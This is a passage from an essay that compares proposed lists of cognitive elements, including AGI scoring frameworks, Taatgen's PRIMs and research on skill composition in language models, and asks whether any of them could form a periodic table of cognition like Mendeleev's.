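| Orient | Selects the inputs that matter most | Follows a chemical trail |
| Valence | Marks things as good or bad | Approaches food and avoids irritants |
| Position | Locates the creature and other things in space | Lines up its body with a chemical gradient |
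| Boundary | Separates the creature from everything else | Controls what crosses its membrane |
| Attune | Adjusts responses to experience | Reacts less to a repeated stimulus |

Page explains his omissions more carefully than most list-makers. He rejects escaping from a predator as an element, although it is necessary and widespread, because it combines Valence, Position, Orient and Arouse. Any one of these can fail while the others work, so an animal can misjudge a threat, mistake its location, miss the way out or fail to summon the energy to run. He also rejects communication as too specialised, and memory because he thinks it is inseparable from Attune.

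By that test, Attune should also be divided into more than one element. Despite his amnesia, Henry Molaison improved from day to day at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. Remembering events and learning a skill both adjust a person to experience, but he lost only the ability to remember events. Boundary is even broader, since it covers a cell membrane, the immune system and a fish that recognises itself in a mirror. Page treats these as a single computation because they all solve the same problem, determining what belongs to the organism. But that makes Boundary a faculty, which different creatures could achieve in unrelated ways.

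Page's first criterion also conflicts with his test for separate primitives. If a creature dies without a primitive, researchers can't remove that primitive completely and see whether the other five still work. They would have to look for partial impairments, which are harder to interpret. For now, he supports the list mainly with examples of each primitive in different species. These examples show that amoebae, fish, insects and mammals face similar problems, but the amoeba rule and the requirement of universality had already excluded any candidate that these species didn't share.

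Page reaches the same six elements by asking what survival requires at a minimum, and he thinks this agreement makes the list more credible. The agreement would be stronger evidence if someone else had derived the six without seeing his list. He calls the theory a working hypothesis and accepts that a different set might meet his criteria.

He thinks his primitives could help diagnose what AI systems lack. For example, he connects Boundary with language models' tendency to invent facts, and Attune with their inability to keep learning after training. He concedes that engineers already have other explanations for these failures, so the matches don't support the theory much.

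### Ten areas from human test theory

The largest recent lists come from researchers who want to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They take ten areas from the CHC model of human abilities, adapt tests designed for people and give each area 10% of the total. These are the points that two OpenAI models received:

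| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

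GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none in storing new long-term memories. To test storage, an examiner might ask the model to recall an address from earlier in the day or the plot of a film it saw last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the models' condition to amnesia. A few months later, Kelly claimed that AI lacked continuous learning, which is much the same weakness.

The uneven scores show that some of the areas can change separately in AI systems. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, mathematics rose by six points while storage stayed at zero. But the areas, which come from differences between people's test scores, are not elements. Hendrycks and colleagues list four parts of reading and writing, including recognising letters and understanding a text. They also acknowledge that the areas depend on one another. Understanding a film, for example, takes vision, hearing and working memory.

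The total depends heavily on which areas are on the list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the version of CHC behind the definition has six more domains, mostly sensory and motor, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out. If they had included all sixteen with equal weights and GPT-5 had scored zero on the extra six, its total would have been 36% instead of 57%. The paper's own model groups eight of the ten areas into two components, crystallised and fluid intelligence, and leaves out vision and hearing.

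*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine and intelligence to its horsepower, which is limited by the weakest components. But the paper's total is the sum of ten scores, so strong areas can make up for weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different total that penalises imbalance. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root would give GPT-5 zero, because one of its scores is zero. The paper averages the results of a range of stricter and more lenient rules, which gives GPT-5 about 24%.

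In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published by AI Frontiers, some of the same researchers nevertheless described GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. A score of 57% doesn't mean that half the work is done, since the remaining points could be much harder to gain than the first ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have published no official scores for newer models. In August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. It reports that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. GPT-5 scored zero on the part of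 the 2025 test that required it to infer unstated rules from feedback, so its profile is probably a poor guide to current systems.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published a competing list from Google DeepMind. They say that earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They drew their own list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. It has eight faculties that they call basic building blocks:

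- *Perception* takes in information through the senses or as text.
- *Generation* produces speech, text and actions.
- *Attention* focuses on some things and ignores others.
- *Learning* acquires knowledge and skills.
- *Memory* stores and retrieves information.
- *Reasoning* draws conclusions.
- *Metacognition* monitors and controls one's own thinking.
- *Executive functions* include planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks.

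Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

The eight faculties are basic only in comparison with those two. Burnell and colleagues divide memory into memory for facts, events, skills and plans, along with the ability to forget, and they divide most of the other faculties too. Some faculties also overlap. They list working memory under executive functions but say it also involves memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Their list therefore works better as an outline of what to test than as a set of elements. They say they weren't trying to write "*the* definitive account" of cognition. They expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to AI, and they expect AI systems to have some abilities that people lack, such as perceiving distances with lasers.

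Their evaluation has three steps:

1. Researchers give an AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them.
2. A large and representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school takes the same tests under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, researchers work out what percentage of people the system beats. The ten results form its profile.

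The paper's profiles describe imaginary systems because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, especially metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The list therefore has no results to compare with the GPT-4 and GPT-5 results.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but not necessarily for all ten together, because different people make up the bottom half each time. If the faculties varied independently, a system at the median on all ten would match only one person in 1,024 on every faculty. Human abilities correlate, but even if every pair correlated .5 and scores followed a bell curve, the share would be one in eleven. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match at least 90% of people on all ten, because at most 1% could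 beat it on each one.

The list also leaves open how a system does something, as long as it succeeds. That makes it easier to compare people with machines, but it causes a problem when an AI can use tools. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. To rule out searching, a tester needs some idea of what counts as remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter and regard searching as a workaround that hides a weak memory. They say the same of keeping a very long record of a conversation because a system can't store anything permanently.

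### Where the lists agree

The two AI lists have a lot in common. Both include memory, perception and reasoning, and both have ten items, though ten is also a convenient number for anyone who wants a score out of 100. But they often put the same ability in different places:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | An area of its own | Part of executive functions |
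| Factual knowledge | An area of its own | Part of memory |
| Mathematics | An area of its own | Part of reasoning and problem solving |
| Planning | Part of reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Understanding other people's beliefs | Part of reasoning | Part of social cognition |
| Attention | No separate area | A faculty of its own |
| Speed | An area of its own | Measured separately, but not a faculty |

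If researchers had discovered natural boundaries in the mind, they should agree on what belongs in each category as well as on the names. Chemists using very different methods find that water contains hydrogen and oxygen in the same proportions. Psychologists have no comparable result that requires them to put planning under reasoning or under executive functions, and either choice may suit a particular test.

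The agreement is also weak evidence because the lists aren't independent. Burnell and colleagues cite the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, and both lists rely on the research and vocabulary of human psychology. Words such as "memory" and "attention" were in use long before anyone ran experiments on what they describe, so any psychologist trying to list all of cognition would probably include them. Ryan Burnell's earlier factor analysis of language models found three factors rather than ten.

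Memory and perception recur much less consistently in lists that started elsewhere. Spelke has no general system for either. Page considered and rejected both memory and sensation, and he explains attention as Orient influenced by Arouse. Titchener based his list on sensations but treated a memory as a collection of images. Association has a better claim to wide support. It is the first of Valiant's operations, and versions of it appear within Page's Attune, in long-term memory storage and in the DeepMind faculty of learning. But philosophers have written about the association of ideas since the seventeenth century, so this idea could also be inherited.

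Agreement would be more convincing if researchers using different methods arrived at the same unexpected division. The limit of about three objects is a modest example, because it appears both in babies choosing crackers and in adults keeping track of visible objects. The ordinary meanings of "object" and "number" don't imply this limit, and a theory with a single system for quantity wouldn't predict it.

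The six lists best meet the criterion that an element should serve many tasks, which is the easiest one to meet by choosing broad categories. But broad categories are also more likely to have simpler parts, which an element should not have.

| List | Items | How its authors found them | No simpler parts | Changes on its own | Serves many tasks | Same in different combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
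| Titchener | More than 44,000 | Trained introspection | Claimed, but impossible to check | Only in large groups | Yes | Doubtful |
| Spelke | 6 | Experiments on babies and animals | Unlikely | Partly shown | Limited | Partly shown |
| Valiant | 4 | Mathematical analysis and simulation | Doubtful, because they overlap | Untested | Yes, by design | Untested in brains |
| Page | 6 | Comparison of species | Doubtful | Mostly untested | Yes | Doubtful |
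| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 | Factor analysis of human test scores | No | Partly shown in AI | Mostly | Untested |
| Burnell and colleagues | 10 | Review of research on human cognition | No | Partly shown in people | Yes | Untested |

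## How cognitive parts combine

Even a correct list of elements wouldn't show how a mind puts them to work together. Parts can make up a whole in at least three ways:

- In a *sum*, each part adds its own amount, whatever the others do. When three people pick apples into one crate, the crate holds the total of what they picked.
- In a *chain*, every step has to succeed. A parcel arrives only if the sorting office, the driver and the courier all do their jobs.
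- In a *compound*, the whole has properties that its parts lack and that depend on how they fit together, as a loaf does.

Kelly's view requires elements of cognition to form compounds. If they merely added up, a new mixture would have a new profile of abilities but would not produce a new kind of thought.

### Mill's two kinds of combination

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill describes a body pushed north by one force and east by another. It ends up where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other, so anyone who knows what each force does alone can work out their combined effect. He calls this mechanical combination. Chemical combination is different. Water, for example, shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and chemists of his time usually had to try a new combination to find out what it would do.

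A whole can be the sum of its parts in one respect and a compound in another. Mill points out that a chemical compound weighs exactly as much as its ingredients, even though its other properties may differ from theirs. Similarly, the time a person takes to solve a puzzle could be the sum of the times for each step, even if the solution depends on how the steps fit together.

Mill's *A System of Logic* applies the contrast to ideas. The idea of an orange consists of simpler ideas of colour, shape, taste and smell, because anyone who thinks about it can pick them out. Other simple ideas blend so completely that nobody can tell them apart. Mill compares them to the seven colours of the spectrum, which generate white when they flash past quickly enough, though they aren't white themselves. In the same way, he says, simple ideas sometimes generate a complex idea instead of composing it. He calls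 this "mental chemistry".

Mill also set a standard for proving that simple ideas produce a complex feeling. Psychologists have to show that the ideas are present whenever the feeling occurs, and that the feeling follows when they introduce the ideas where they were missing. Even then, he says, they would have to study the feeling itself, just as nobody could deduce the properties of sulphuric acid from those of oxygen and sulphur. But he hoped that chemists would one day find rules for predicting a compound's properties from its elements.

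### Ten steps in a row

A chain is easy to mistake for a compound. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time, and success at one makes no difference to the others, all ten succeed 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%. Small changes in the steps make a large difference to the whole:

| Success rate of each step | Success rate of all ten |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

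A learner whose success rate at each step rises from 80% to 95% goes from nearly always failing the whole task to succeeding more often than not. Someone who saw only the final results might think she had gained a new ability, although she only got better at steps she could already do.

Researchers can also test the calculation by measuring each step separately, multiplying the success rates and comparing the result with how often people complete the whole task. If people complete it 15% of the time instead of the predicted 35%, the steps probably interfere with one another. For example, one step may use up attention that the next one needs. If they complete it 60% of the time, later steps may be correcting earlier mistakes.

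A task's success rate can also exceed the 35% expected if the steps were independent because the same people tend to fail at several steps. Suppose half the people in a study succeed at each of the ten steps 99% of the time and the other half 81% of the time. The average for each step is still 90%, but the two halves complete the task 90% and 12% of the time, which averages 51%, even though no step has helped another. In the extreme case, all the failures happen in the same attempts, and the task succeeds 90% of the time. At the other extreme, every attempt fails at exactly one step, and the task never succeeds.

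Researchers therefore have to intervene, as Mill recommended. They can do one step for the participant and see whether performance on the others improves. If the steps are independent, supplying one correct answer should raise the overall success rate from 35% to 39% (0.9⁹) without changing the success rates of the other nine steps.

### Elements that only compare and copy

Niels Taatgen, in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013), gives one of the most detailed accounts of how small mental parts build up into skills. Psychologists had usually modelled skills with production rules, which have the form "if this is the situation, do that". A rule for adding columns of figures might say when to carry a one. Such rules do several things at once and mention the content of the task, so few of them are any use in other tasks. Taatgen, of the University of Groningen, broke them down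 into primitive information-processing elements, or PRIMs. His theory works like this:

1. Separate modules for seeing, remembering and acting place their results in a shared workspace with a fixed number of slots.
2. A PRIM either compares the contents of two slots, checks whether a slot is empty, or copies the contents of one slot into another. It works the same way whatever the slots contain.
3. A beginner keeps the instructions for a task in memory, and retrieves them one at a time to find out which PRIM comes next.
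4. With practice, PRIMs that often follow one another merge into larger units. Many of these units still don't mention the content of the task, so other tasks can use them.
5. With more practice, the units merge with the content. The result is a fast rule that works for only one task.

Taatgen's example is counting from 2 to 5. The program copies the first number into working memory, says it, and retrieves the next number from long-term memory. It then compares this new number with the final number. If they match, it stops. Otherwise, it copies the new number into working memory and repeats the cycle.

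The program can answer the question "Is a canary an animal?" by retrieving "a canary is a bird" and then "a bird is an animal", checking each time whether it has reached the word in the question. It compares and copies in almost the same way as when it counts, so a program that has learned to count already has most of the units it needs to answer the question.

Counting is a compound in this theory because no single act of comparing or copying amounts to counting. The order of the acts also matters, since a program that compared before retrieving anything would have nothing to compare. Kelly expects the properties of his compounds to be hard to visualise, but anyone can trace how these parts produce counting, so at least some mental compounds could be easy to follow.

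### Moving from one text editor to another

Taatgen tested the theory against an experiment that Mark Singley and John Anderson published in 1985. Students from a secretarial school spent three hours a day for six days correcting marked-up pages on a computer. Some used only Emacs, which shows a page of text. Others began with ED or EDT, which show one line at a time, and later switched to Emacs.

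Singley and Anderson measured how much of the benefit of practice carried over to a new editor:

transfer = (first-day time − time after switching) / (first-day time − time with constant use) × 100%

For example, people who started on ED took 115 seconds per correction on the first day. Those who had used EDT for two days took 46 seconds when they switched to ED, and those who had used ED all along took 44. Practice with EDT therefore saved 69 seconds, compared with 71 for practice with ED, so transfer was 69/71, or 97%.

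To explain the results, Singley and Anderson had counted how many production rules the editors shared. Taatgen instead had his program learn the editors in the same order as the students. The table covers the time people spent planning, where most of the learning took place:

| Planning stage | Switch | People | Shared production rules | PRIMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
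| Finding the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Finding the line | Either to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Changing the line | Either to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

On average, predictions based on shared rules differ from the human figures by about 20 percentage points, while predictions based on PRIMs differ by 6 or 7. The gap is largest for Emacs, which shares few complete rules with the other two editors. For instance, deleting a line takes a different keystroke in each editor, but the comparing and copying are the same. People seem to carry over pieces of skill smaller than a whole rule.

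The fit is impressive but doesn't show that PRIMs are the smallest parts of skill. Taatgen wrote the instructions for each editor himself, long after the results were known. His program also orders the steps to overlap as much as possible with earlier tasks, on the grounds that people try to reuse what they know. This ordering makes transfer more likely. According to *Toward Unifying Cognitive Architecture and Neural Task Set Theories*, the program needs a separate timing adjustment for each task, which implies that the theory leaves out some of the mental work. Elements of a slightly different size might have fitted the data equally well.

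Taatgen also uses PRIMs to explain transfer between tasks with nothing obvious in common. In a 2009 study, practice at switching between tasks improved people's performance on the Stroop test, in which they name the colour a word is printed in and ignore the word itself. But the evidence for such transfer is mixed. In a famous study, memory training raised scores on Raven's matrices, but several attempts to repeat the result failed, and a large study in 2010 found no transfer between dissimilar tasks. The case for reusable parts is therefore much stronger for similar tasks.

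Later versions of the theory add larger reusable parts. The University of Groningen's *PRIMs Cognitive Architecture* defines a skill as the largest set of instructions that several tasks can share. Someone who already has the right skills can do a new task by connecting them, which could explain why people manage many new tasks with hardly any teaching.

### Skills in trained networks

Researchers can control what an artificial network learns, so they can look for reusable parts more directly than in people. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn skills in separate units called quanta. In their model, a network either has a given unit or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first.

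In their model, separate jumps can produce smooth progress. Suppose the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. A network that has learned the ten most common skills fails in about 5.8% of cases, and one that has learned a hundred fails in about 0.6%. The network learns each skill all at once, but its failure rate falls smoothly, by roughly a factor of ten for every tenfold increase in skills.

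Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on many artificial tasks at once and saw this pattern, with sudden progress on each task and a smooth average. In a small language model, they found groups of predictions that seemed to rely on the same skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. But the model improved suddenly on some words and gradually on others. They suggested that the gradual cases draw on several units, although one would also expect gradual improvement if there were no units.

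In its simplest form, the quantization model assumes that each case depends on one skill, so a network's total failures are the sum of the cases that depend on each skill it lacks. Evidence for the model is therefore evidence that skills are separate, but not that networks can recombine them.

A model that could combine skills freely would need to learn only ten basic skills to perform 1,000 possible three-step tasks, assuming order matters and skills can repeat. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) examined whether models can do this from examples in a prompt. It found that success depends on identifying the task as a combination of skills and matching each skill to the right step.

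Several researchers have asked whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills. In this training, a model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers, which makes the model more likely to use successful methods again. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) defines skills as reusable primitives and distinguishes three levels of complexity in how they depend on one another. It uses algorithmic tasks because their component skills are explicit. With ordinary questions, researchers can't be sure which skills a model needed or whether it had seen the same combination before.

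Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a number game called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They drew each answer as a tree, in which every branch is a smaller calculation that could occur in other answers. For example, the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make:

- (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40, a balanced tree with two separate calculations that meet at the end
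- ((7 − 2) × 5) + 3 = 28, a deeper tree that leans to the left
- 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)) = 28, the same tree leaning to the right

After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and produce trees with new shapes. The new shapes are stronger evidence of recombination, because a model could handle extra numbers just by continuing for longer, but it has to combine familiar calculations differently to produce a new shape. Park and colleagues conclude that the models reused parts of earlier solutions.

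The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones, and remained unreliable on trees that lean to the right. This is hard to explain if their arithmetic skills simply form a chain, because the second and third answers above use the same three calculations and should then be equally easy. One likely reason for the difference is that a model writes from left to right, so in the third answer it has to write "3 +" before it has worked out the rest.

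These results are good evidence that models can recombine small arithmetic skills, but weaker evidence about how they do it. A tree describes the form of an answer, and a model could have found that answer by trying combinations until one worked. Unlike most real problems, Countdown also has few rules and an exact check on every answer.

### Rearranging the elements of reasoning

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, looked at larger parts and a much wider range of problems. They drew up a list of 28 cognitive elements from earlier research, in four groups:

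- four properties of sound reasoning, such as logical coherence
- five controls, such as choosing a strategy and judging one's own knowledge
- seven ways of organising information, such as by cause or by time
- twelve operations, such as breaking a problem down, checking a step and working backwards from the goal

The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to mark where each element appeared in about 192,000 written reasoning traces from 18 sources, mostly openly available language models, and in 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. Every element that people used on a shared set of 30 problems also appeared in the models' traces, but people and models used the elements differently. Models usually started working towards a solution straight away, whereas successful traces more often began by picking out the relevant facts. Coherence was 77% more prominent in people's correct answers than in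 their incorrect ones, but the models' reasoning stayed coherent even when it was wrong.

So far this shows only which elements go with success. To test whether a better arrangement causes it, Li and colleagues worked out the typical sequence of elements in successful traces for each type of problem, turned it into written advice and put that advice before the question. For a moral or political dilemma, a model might read that it should first identify the values in conflict, then list possible resolutions, then follow up the consequences of each. They gave 15 models 50 problems of each type, half of which the model had originally got right. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

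| Models | All problems | Problems without a clear solution | Dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weakest | −3.6 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Five strongest | +5.3 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| All 15 | +0.9 | +4.4 | +10.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have reasoning abilities that they don't use unless prompted. The results fit this, since a model can benefit from advice about arranging its skills only if it has them. But strong models may also be better at following long instructions of any kind. Comparing the advice with the same elements in a scrambled order would give the strongest evidence that arrangement matters, because a gain over no advice could come from the elements, their order or a prompt to take more care.

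The large gain on dilemmas calls for particular caution because some of it may mean that the models had started to answer more like Claude. Dilemmas have no correct answer to check against, so GPT-4.1 compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the advice.

Most of the 28 items are also poor candidates for elements in the strict sense. Li and colleagues describe coherence as a property that valid reasoning must have, which makes it more like a quality of the finished reasoning than one of its parts. Another item, breaking a problem down and putting the results together, involves at least two operations. The list is useful for describing what reasoners do, but a label on a piece of text doesn't show that one process in the network produced it.

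### Processes that help when others are stuck

In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2018) proposes that the most important thing about mental processes is how they help one another when they get stuck. He argues that a general intelligence needs several processes for creating knowledge, each suited to one kind of memory, such as memory for facts, skills or events. Each process eventually meets a problem with too many possibilities to search. Cognitive synergy means that another process can then help it continue.

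A student stuck on a geometry proof after 20 minutes of algebra might draw the figure, notice two identical triangles and return to the algebra with a new equation. Switching to the figure helps if drawing it, studying it and translating what she sees back into symbols takes less effort than continuing with algebra alone. Goertzel expresses a similar idea as an inequality that compares the effort different methods need to reach the same result.

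Help of this kind would make a chain more reliable than its separate steps suggest. If another process corrected half the failures at each of ten steps, each step's success rate would rise from 90% to 95%, and the whole chain's from 35% to 60%. In the theory of mutualism, abilities also help each other, but over years of growth rather than during a single problem.

Goertzel's paper defines synergy and describes how it might work in an AI design called PrimeAGI, but defining synergy doesn't show that minds have it. A test would need a system whose processes researchers can disconnect. Suppose two processes each solve 40 out of 100 problems alone. If their successes are independent, they will solve 64 between them without cooperating. If the connected pair solves 80 with the same total computing time, the exchange between the processes accounts for the other 16.

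Researchers would then have to show that the help matters because it comes when a process is stuck. They could let the processes exchange results only when one stops making progress, and compare this with the same number of exchanges at random times. If random exchanges worked just as well, the processes would be cooperating, but not in the way Goertzel describes.

### Small parts and named faculties

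The evidence for recombination is strongest when the parts are small and researchers know what they are. Language models trained on Countdown reuse short calculations in new arrangements. People who switch text editors reuse something smaller than a complete rule, which may well be Taatgen's elements for comparing and copying. Anderson's theory of neural reuse is consistent with these findings.

There is much less evidence that faculties such as planning or long-term memory, the parts Kelly names, can be recombined. Li and colleagues come closest, because they rearranged operations with ordinary names and some models did better. But they only changed the order in which a model used abilities it already had. They didn't add a faculty to a mind that lacked it, or show that the same faculty works unchanged in two different minds.

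A mind built from small elements still needs faculties. In Taatgen's theory, large modules handle vision, memory and movement, and the small elements (PRIMs) only pass information between them. A mind could therefore have a few large, fixed parts and many small operations that connect them in new ways for each task. The number of operations depends on how many slots the workspace has, which Taatgen expected to change as he added modules. His 2013 program started with 1,188 elements for comparing and 504 for copying, and hardly any of them would have a name in Kelly's chart of 49.

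## Whether the elements could form a periodic table

Anyone can arrange a list of cognitive elements in rows and columns, whether the elements are small operations or broad faculties. But chemists can also use an element's position in the periodic table to predict properties that nobody has measured yet.

### How Mendeleev's table works

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published his first periodic table in 1869. He listed the known elements in order of atomic weight, which is roughly how many times heavier an atom is than a hydrogen atom, and found that similar properties kept recurring. Lithium, for example, is a soft metal that reacts with water. The next six elements known at the time are very different, but the seventh, sodium, is also a soft metal that reacts with water, and so is potassium, seven places further on in his list. Chemists call this recurrence periodicity, and Mendeleev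 used it to arrange similar elements in groups.

Mendeleev could tell from the groups where elements were missing. After zinc, the next known element by weight was arsenic, which behaves like phosphorus. Putting it straight after zinc would have placed it in the same group as aluminium. He left two gaps, for unknown relatives of aluminium and silicon, so that arsenic was in the same group as phosphorus.

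He estimated the properties of a missing element from the elements around it, as Stewart (2018) explains in *Mendeleev’s predictions*. Silicon's unknown relative, which he called eka-silicon, belonged between silicon and tin in its group, with weights of 28 and 118. Zinc (65) and arsenic (75) were close by in order of weight. The average of the four is 71.5, and Mendeleev predicted 72. In 1886 the German chemist Clemens Winkler discovered germanium, which matched the prediction well:

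| Property | Eka-silicon (predicted) | Germanium (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.6 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Melting point | High | 938 °C |
| Density of its oxide (g/cm³) | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Boiling point of its chloride | Below 100 °C | 86.5 °C |
| Density of its chloride (g/cm³) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

An element's position in the table could also reveal a bad measurement. In 1869 Mendeleev placed uranium between cadmium and tin because chemists thought its atomic weight was less than half the true figure. According to Le Moyne College, indium belongs there, and Mendeleev put it there in his next version.

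Stewart counts three detailed predictions by Mendeleev, all correct, and ten made in passing, of which five were correct. The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri added to the failures two gases lighter than hydrogen that don't exist, and put the success rate at about half. Stewart is more generous because the five failed predictions all come from one mistake. They fall in the region of the lanthanides, a run of very similar metals that had no proper place in Mendeleev's table. Mendeleev hadn't derived the two light gases from the properties of any known element, so they are weak evidence about his method.

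Scerri and Worrall (2001) argue in *Prediction and the Periodic Table* that the table's fit with facts already known counted as much as its successful predictions in persuading chemists to accept it. Their main example is argon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything. Mendeleev had not predicted it, but chemists found that argon and similar gases fitted into the table as a new group. Scerri and Worrall largely share the view that whether a theorist fudged the theory to fit the facts matters more than whether the facts or the theory came first.

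The explanation for the pattern came decades later. From 1913, physicists could order the elements by atomic number, the number of protons in an atom's nucleus. Tellurium is heavier than iodine but has to come before it for each to be grouped with similar elements. Atomic number gives that order, because tellurium has 52 protons and iodine has 53. The lengths of the rows come from the electrons, which fill sets of places that hold 2, 6, 10 or 14. A row has 2 elements, or 2 + 6 = 8, or 2 + 6 + 10 = 18, or 2 + 6 + 10 + 14 = 32. Elements in the same group behave alike because their outer electrons have similar arrangements. Mendeleev's system broke down where electrons first start to fill the set of 14.

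The periodic table can still mislead. Oganesson, element 118, is in the same group as argon, an unreactive gas, but Future of Matter's *Maps of Matter* describes calculations predicting that oganesson is solid at room temperature and perhaps reactive. This doesn't count against the table as a scientific tool, because its predictions are informative only if they could be wrong.

The history suggests four tests for a periodic table of anything else:

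- *Order.* One quantity puts the elements in sequence.
- *Recurrence.* Properties that the sequence doesn't depend on come round again at regular intervals.
- *Gaps.* An empty place lets researchers predict measurable properties of something they haven't found.
- *Explanation.* A deeper theory accounts for the pattern.

Mendeleev's table was useful for more than forty years without an explanation, so a table of cognition could be too.

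### Kelly's chart

Kelly published his chart in September 2025, after asking ChatGPT to draft it. In his essay on The Technium, he explains that each column is a family, such as Perception, Reasoning or Learning. The rows are stages in a cycle of thought, from sensing at the top to "reflect & align" at the bottom. The Safety column, for instance, has uncertainty estimation at the top, verification lower down, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, at the bottom.

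The essay gives the number of elements as 49. Two readers disputed this in a Hacker News discussion, one counting 56 elements and the other describing a seven-by-eight grid. A grid of that size would hold 49 elements if seven of its cells were headings. Whichever count is right, Kelly's chart has no rule for how many elements there should be, so nobody could find a mistake in it by counting. In chemistry they could, because electrons determine the number of places in each row, and a row of 19 would be an obvious mistake.

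The chart doesn't order its elements by a quantity. Its rows are a sequence of stages of thought, but a stage isn't an amount of anything, and in a cycle the last stage leads back to the first. Its columns have no order, so swapping Perception with Learning would make no difference, while swapping two groups in the chemical table would put the elements out of sequence.

Recurrence is harder to judge. Elements in a column share a family and elements in a row share a stage only because they were sorted that way, so evidence of recurrence would have to come from a property that wasn't used in the sorting. The colours might provide one, since they show how far engineers have got with each element: red for those they can reproduce robustly, orange for those that need extra support from other software, and yellow for promising research. If elements at the same stage tended to have the same colour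 in every family, the pattern would need explaining. Kelly doesn't report such a pattern, and if there were one, it might reflect the priorities of AI companies more than the structure of minds.

Suppose the cell for learning at the reflecting stage were empty. A researcher could infer that some kind of learning might happen during reflection, but only by combining the two labels. She couldn't use the neighboring cells to estimate how fast such learning is, which tasks need it, or what mistakes a person without it would make. Kelly expects the chart to omit many elements, but unlike Mendeleev, he has no way to tell where they belong.

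The placement of elements also looks arbitrary. Kelly's chart puts theory of mind under Safety, Hendrycks and colleagues put it under reasoning, and Google DeepMind puts it under social cognition. If position carried information, these three placements would lead to different predictions.

Kelly doesn't claim much for the chart and suspects that many of its elements are less distinct than they look. Five months later, he wrote that a periodic table of cognition still didn't exist.

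### Guilford's search for missing abilities

Psychologists have already tried out a table with gaps. Guilford (1967), in *The Nature of Human Intelligence*, proposed that every intellectual ability combines an operation, a content and a product:

- The *operation* is what the mind does, such as understanding, remembering or judging.
- The *content* is the material it works on, such as shapes, symbols, meanings or other people's behaviour.
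- The *product* is the form of the result. It may be a single item, a class of items, a relation between them, a system, a transformation or an implication.

Guilford combined five operations, four contents and six products to get 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 abilities. Special Education Notes gives the example of the analogy "lawyer is to client as doctor is to what?" To solve it, a person has to understand (the operation) a relation (the product) between meanings (the content).

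Many of the 120 places had no known ability in them when Guilford started, so he treated them as predictions. For each missing ability, he wrote several tests that ought to need it, gave them to a group of people along with other tests, and used factor analysis to see whether the new tests formed a factor of their own. This was a more serious attempt at prediction than Kelly's chart allows, because the new tests could have failed to go together. Guilford and Hoepfner (1966) set out the factors and their tests in *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966*.

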